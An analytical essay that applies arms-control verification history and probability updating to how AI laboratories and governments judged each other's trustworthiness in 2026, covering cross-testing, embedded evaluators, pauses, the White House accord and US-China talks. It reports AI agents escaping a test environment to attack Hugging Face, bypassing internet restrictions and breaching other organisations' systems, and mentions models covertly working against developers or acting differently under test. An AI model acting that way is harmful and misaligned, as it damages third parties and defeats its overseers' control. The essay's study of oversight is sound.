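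Iran kept to the main limits of the 2015 nuclear deal for about a year after the United States left, then began to exceed them in July 2019. By then, renewed American sanctions had removed most of what Iran gained by complying. Its conduct in 2019 is therefore weak evidence of what it would have done if the United States had stayed, and does not show that the earlier distrust of Iran was justified. Iran also had to revise its trust in the United States, having learned that an American president could abandon an agreement while the other side was complying, even if his predecessor had meant to keep it.

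### Why famous cases mislead

Four of these five cases involve a breach, a disastrous misjudgement or a broken agreement. Historians study such cases because they mattered and because scandals and inquiries make documents public. Routine inspections that find no violations don't lead to inquiries.

Famous cases can make governments seem worse at judging compliance than they are. Suppose governments judge a rival's compliance correctly 90 times in 100. If historians write about half of the ten mistakes but only one in twenty of the correct judgements, they will describe about five mistakes and four or five successes. A reader would conclude that governments are wrong about half the time. The famous cases are useful for learning how judgements go wrong, but A can't use them to estimate the error rates it needs for its own calculations.

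### What carries over to AI

The dispute over the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar could easily recur in an AI agreement. If A and B ban large training runs but exempt safety research, B can describe a forbidden run as research, just as Soviet officials described an early-warning radar as a space tracker. A limit on the computing used in any run would be better, since inspectors wouldn't have to judge B's purpose. But the 9M729 missile was subject to a numerical limit on range, and the parties still argued because they had no agreed way to measure it. A and B would need to agree on how to measure computing before a dispute arose.

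A should also record whether it thinks B broke a promise separately from why it thinks B did so, and ask different people to make the two judgements. American officials almost all agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about its purpose, and the British assessment gave them a second opinion from an ally with less at stake in the public accusation. Two laboratories could ask a third party for a similar second opinion.

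The comparison is weaker where inspectors have to count. An American inspector could watch an SS-20 burn and know that the Soviet Union had one fewer. B could delete a forbidden model in front of A's inspectors and still have a copy, so deleting a model is a less convincing concession than destroying a missile. Inspectors also can't tell training runs apart by visible size, as they could with the missiles at Votkinsk.

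AI inspectors would also start with little experience. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957 when it examined South Africa's uranium. Yet in the 1980s its inspectors had visited declared sites in Iraq while a secret weapons programme went on elsewhere. A laboratory is less able than a government to check on rivals, because it has no satellites or spies and must rely on what its government chooses to share.

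The greatest difference between arms control and AI agreements may be how much time there is to respond to a suspected breach. The radar was still unfinished six years after American satellites found it, so Washington could argue, wait and apply pressure without facing a working defence. If B needs only three months to train a model, A can't take six years to decide what B is doing. The closest equivalent to the radar is a very large data centre, which also takes a long time to build. Arms control is therefore a better guide to promises about building data centres than to promises about how they are used.

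## How AI laboratories and governments have judged each other's conduct

Historians can now read what American officials told each other about the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the equivalent papers on AI are still private. Only a few people know how far Anthropic's managers trust OpenAI's, or how far Washington trusts Beijing, and their public statements also serve other purposes. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, as Murgia noted in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*. Their executives therefore had reason to sound careful without alarming investors.

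A laboratory's or government's actions are better evidence than its words, especially actions that change who has access to its systems, what it monitors, what it commits to or how it spends money. In February 2026, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, refused to hold hands for a photograph at a summit in India. In September, Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that the industry should watch its pace. Both gestures were easy to make. Around the same time, according to Murgia, OpenAI spent millions of dollars and used about 10,000 AI agents on a famous mathematical problem that a mathematician and his collaborator at Anthropic had been close to solving. A rival could learn more about how hard OpenAI was competing, at least until then, from that spending than from either gesture.

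A laboratory that gives outside evaluators access makes itself easier to trust, but even if this requires a sacrifice, it doesn't show that the laboratory trusts anyone else. The laboratory would show trust in a rival by relying on it, for instance by extending its own pause because the rival had paused.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published the results that August. They relaxed some safeguards so that the tests could measure the models' underlying behaviour. Anthropic reported that some OpenAI models helped too readily with simulated misuse, while OpenAI reported that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions. The exchange exposed each company to some bad publicity but revealed few of its secrets, since customers could already use the same models.

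Also in August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. Anthropic treated OpenAI's reliability as a customer separately from its reliability as a partner in safety research, which fits the pattern Downs and Jones describe.

OpenAI and Anthropic's talks on a second exchange of model tests got as far as involving lawyers. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks in September 2026, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, dated them to earlier in the year. Under the proposed contract, each company could test the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither could keep the other's data.

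Later accounts disagree about what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described negotiations that were still going on. According to AzerNEWS' *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*, it was unclear whether the companies had finalized the agreement before OpenAI's security incidents that summer. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investors' website, reported that the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage. These accounts seem to come from the same original story, so a third laboratory shouldn't treat them as independent confirmation of one another.

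If the deal did lapse, that is weak evidence of distrust, because the lawyers may have failed to agree on data, or OpenAI may have needed its safety staff elsewhere after the incidents. The decision to use a binding contract could mean that the companies trusted each other less than in 2025, or that they were planning more serious tests.

The tests would also have missed what worried people most in 2026. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the summer's best-known incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that much of the danger depends on a company's procedures and that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Under a contract limited to commercial models, each laboratory would have learned little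 about what the other was running internally.

### Incidents, disclosures and pauses

In that incident, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The dates below come from three 2026 documents: OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* and Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

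| Company | When its agents acted | How the incident came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Anthropic | From April onwards | Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organisations on 30 July |
| OpenAI | 20 September | OpenAI reported the incident by 25 September |

OpenAI took at most five days to report the September incident, while Anthropic took more than three months to report its earliest breach, which happened in April. But a rival should measure the delay from the day managers learned of an incident, not the day it happened. If Anthropic discovered the April breach only in late July, it disclosed the breach quickly but had been monitoring badly. If its managers had known since April, the delay would be a reason to doubt their honesty.

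OpenAI and Anthropic also had different amounts to lose by making their admissions. OpenAI could hardly have hidden the July attack once Hugging Face had published it. Anthropic's disclosure may have been more voluntary, but it came two weeks later, when an admission would attract less attention than it would have in June. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a "wave of admissions" after the Hugging Face attack, and an opportunistic company has less to lose by making an admission when several others are doing the same.

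Counting known incidents is a poor way to compare laboratories. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. Suppose two laboratories each have 20 incidents. One has good monitoring, finds 16 and publishes them all, while the other finds and publishes four. A rival that judged by the count would trust the second laboratory more, even though the first has better monitoring.

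Bonta also blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety, which would make the incidents a failure of integrity as well as competence. He is a prosecutor with political interests, but his allegation is still better evidence than an ordinary speech because OpenAI can contest it in court and a judge may order the company to hand over records.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in response to the summer's incidents. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it halted training aimed at product releases for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI began a broader pause in September, and Anthropic postponed training its next model until January 2027.

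A competitor could see that a company had announced a pause and, later, that expected products hadn't appeared, but it couldn't see whether the company's computers had stopped running. The pauses were probably expensive for companies competing this closely. However, neither company made its pause depend on the other's, so the pauses are poor evidence that either trusted its rival to hold back.

Unilateral pauses may be better evidence about a laboratory's incentives than about its trustworthiness. A laboratory that pauses alone may have concluded that rushing a model would hurt its builder, which would make the race a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. It may also have needed its engineers to repair the safeguards, or wanted to calm regulators.

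The August pause ended when OpenAI restarted its largest run. Under the condition OpenAI set for the September pause, it must be confident of additional safeguards before resuming, and it will judge for itself when it is. In November, OpenAI agreed to let outsiders examine its largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A rival couldn't tell from that agreement whether the run came before or after the September pause.

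### The proposal to slow down and the antitrust suit

On 12 September, Amodei published a proposal for independent evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators whatever anyone else did. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reports that Altman pledged to match that step and that Elon Musk, who runs a competing laboratory, replied "Dario is right".

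The pledge on evaluators was the more informative part of this exchange, because a company that admits outsiders risks its secrets and reputation, and the outsiders can report whether it gave them access. Endorsing a slower pace risked much less, and Murgia noted that both companies insisted they would keep training new generations of models.

Altman's endorsement was also weak evidence that Amodei's essay had changed his mind about Anthropic. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Whatever trust that work required must have existed before the public exchange.

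On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies broke American antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want an injunction and three times their losses. *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the plaintiffs accept the safety case for slowing down but object to companies arranging it privately.

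The plaintiffs' case rests almost entirely on public remarks. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Two days later, Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin working on safety. Stan explains that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's as proof that they intended to go ahead regardless. A court may reject that reading, since Altman could have meant safety work that requires no agreement with competitors.

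The suit nevertheless makes a laboratory's silence weaker evidence that it doesn't mean to coordinate. Suppose A, a rival of laboratory B, thinks there is a 60% chance that B means to coordinate. Suppose also that before the suit, a laboratory that meant to coordinate had an 80% chance of saying so publicly, and one that didn't had a 30% chance of claiming the same. If B stayed silent, A's estimate should have fallen to 30%. If lawyers cut those chances to 30% and 10% after the suit, the same silence should lower A's estimate only to 54%, because B may be following legal advice.

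The suit also gives laboratories a reason to keep their promises to each other vague or unwritten, which makes later breaches harder to prove. But if the case proceeds, the plaintiffs may obtain internal messages, and court records could one day help show what happened, as declassified files did for the Siberian radar.

A government exemption would remove much of the legal risk, but Trump dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a "HOAX". In the following weeks, the laboratories made the clearest progress on admitting evaluators, which each could do without an agreement with a competitor. That progress is therefore weak evidence of whether they trusted each other to slow down.

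### Outside evaluators enter the laboratories

Anthropic acted first, and by 15 October it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The six evaluators have company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

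Outsiders may not see everything even when a laboratory has no veto. METR separately investigated how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's research. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

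The investigation also showed that rivals can miss an acceleration if they watch only released products. This one became clear only when analysts included unreleased models that Anthropic used internally. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. Crossing it would not automatically oblige the company to pause, because its promises to delay now depend on what competitors do.

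The report could lead a rival to trust Anthropic's statements about itself more, because Anthropic let outsiders publish an awkward finding. But the rival might also trust Anthropic less to hold back, because a laboratory whose research is speeding up may soon have much more to gain from racing.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements under which four organisations work with material from inside its development process. Depending on the task, this can include partly trained models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described outside assessments as evaluations of frontier models that could confirm or add to the company's safety claims.

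| Organisation | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
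| Goodfire | Study the internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

Apollo's staff work under tighter conditions than OpenAI's employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes their access as "scoped". OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, even when it is evidence for their conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can say so.

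Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge. He noticed that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. He feared the company was retreating from that stronger pledge, though he hoped the pilot would lead to fuller access.

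### Working through OpenAI's pledge

A rival laboratory, A, can apply the steps in order to Altman's pledge. The probabilities below are invented and don't describe the real OpenAI. As in the running example, A initially believes there is a 0.6 chance that OpenAI is the reliable type.

Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic, and Anthropic began to give employee-like access in October, so by November OpenAI had something definite to match. But "employee-like" is vague, there is no procedure for amending a chief executive's public pledge, and nobody has the authority to settle a dispute about it. OpenAI also calls the agreements a first phase. A should therefore record the pledge as unfulfilled so far, not as broken.

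**The evidence.** Before November, A could have written down how likely each type was to do each of three things:

| OpenAI's conduct | Reliable type | Opportunist type | Probability that OpenAI is reliable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants employee-level access | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Grants limited access with public reports | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Admits nobody | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

OpenAI's conduct fits the middle row, so A's estimate should fall from 0.60 to 0.57, and an observer who started at 0.30 should end at 0.28. Neither those who praised the agreements nor those who condemned them had good reason to change their opinion of the company much.

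**Verification.** A knows which row applies because the evaluators published their conditions. If A had known only that OpenAI had admitted some evaluators, it could not have told the first row from the second, and its estimate should have risen to 0.69. The evaluators' right to describe the limits of their access is therefore very useful to outsiders, even before the evaluators report findings.

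OpenAI may have restricted access to protect trade secrets or to improve security after the summer's incidents. It may also have been responding to California's lawsuit, since the state could use anything the evaluators published. If the lawsuit would make a reliable company choose limited access six times in ten but leave an opportunist's behaviour unchanged, A's estimate should rise to 0.64. A modest change in one assumption therefore reverses the direction of the update, so A has good reason not to base any plans on that update.

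**The earlier record.** If A's starting estimate already reflects the Hugging Face attack and the pauses, A must not count them again here.

The pledge is most relevant to other promises to admit outsiders, such as the accord's requirement for an auditor, because the same worries about secrecy and lawsuits affect both. It is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would keep a limit on training.

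A loses little by waiting, so it can ask OpenAI for a timetable and see what happens when the pilots end. If a reliable company would then widen access with probability 0.6 and an opportunist with probability 0.2, wider access would raise A's estimate that OpenAI is reliable from 0.57 to 0.80, and a refusal would lower it to 0.40. A should learn more from that decision than from the November announcement.

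### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company signed a one-page accord. It provides for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

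The accord gave rivals little to check until administration officials met the signatories on 3 December. The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

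Rivals will learn more from some companies meeting these deadlines than from others. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators in their offices, so even an opportunistic company in their position would probably meet the auditor deadline. A company that had never admitted outsiders would give up more by hiring a demanding auditor. But any company can hire an undemanding one, so a rival should check what the auditor can see and publish before giving the company much credit for signing a contract.

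The accord is weak evidence that the administration trusts the companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". A government might choose self-policing because it expects the companies to behave, because it thinks the danger is small, or because it fears losing its lead over China. Trump's "HOAX" remark fits a belief that the danger is small better than it fits trust in the companies.

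Monitoring is a better guide to the government's trust in the companies. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release. If officials stopped using that system because the companies had auditors, they would be relying on the companies more than before. The December meeting is slight evidence against such a shift, since the administration followed up a vague promise with dates.

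In February 2026, Anthropic opposed the use of AI for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance, and the administration publicly cut ties with it. Murgia describes how OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The agreement was some evidence of what OpenAI would do when a competitor's restraint created an opening, but it wasn't a breach, because OpenAI hadn't promised to stand with Anthropic. OpenAI said it had negotiated its safeguards independently.

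Anthropic signed the accord seven months later. Relations may have recovered, or Anthropic may have learned how damaging it was to refuse this administration. California sued OpenAI while federal officials were still working with the company on a voluntary basis. The two governments responded very differently to the same incidents, as the signatories of the Iran agreement did to the same inspection reports.

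### The United States and China

Chinese state media saw Amodei's proposal as a move against China. China Daily called it a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware. That view had some basis, because Amodei had written that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead.

To Beijing, the proposal was weak evidence of restraint, because American laboratories might have made it whether they sincerely feared their own systems or only wanted to stay ahead. Laboratories that only wanted to stay ahead would have been less likely to make an offer that also reduced the American lead, but such an offer would have been less likely to win support in Washington.

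Beijing's conduct was more open than what its newspapers wrote. On 25 and 26 September, two weeks after the essay, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows slight differences between their statements. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and promised the next exchange by November, while the Chinese text has an "AI Dialogue" in November. The different names probably don't matter much. A disagreement about what counts as an incident would matter more, because one side could then think the other had hidden something it never promised to report.

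US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected.

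Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination against AI risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology. The leaders discussed AI within the promised month. It is less clear whether officials held the separate exchange on testing that Bessent had described, and a government tracking whether commitments were kept should not treat a summit conversation as a substitute for that exchange.

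The leaders' warmth in Shenzhen is weak evidence of trust. Trump spoke of his "very special relationship" with Xi, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The chip rules are better evidence of how Washington saw the rivalry, because they cost American companies some business and angered Beijing just before the summit. But the rules concern what China might do with computing power, not whether it would report an accident, so the United States could reasonably restrict chips and still believe a Chinese warning.

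The incident channel is easy to set up, but a government that uses it to report an accident admits a weakness to its main rival. Suppose a serious accident happens in one calendar quarter out of five, and that a reliable government would report 80% of these accidents and an opportunist 20%. If the other side starts with a 60% estimate that the government is reliable, a report should raise that to 86%, even though the report is bad news. A quarter without a report should lower it only to 57%, since there may have been nothing to report. After a year without reports, it should be about 47%.
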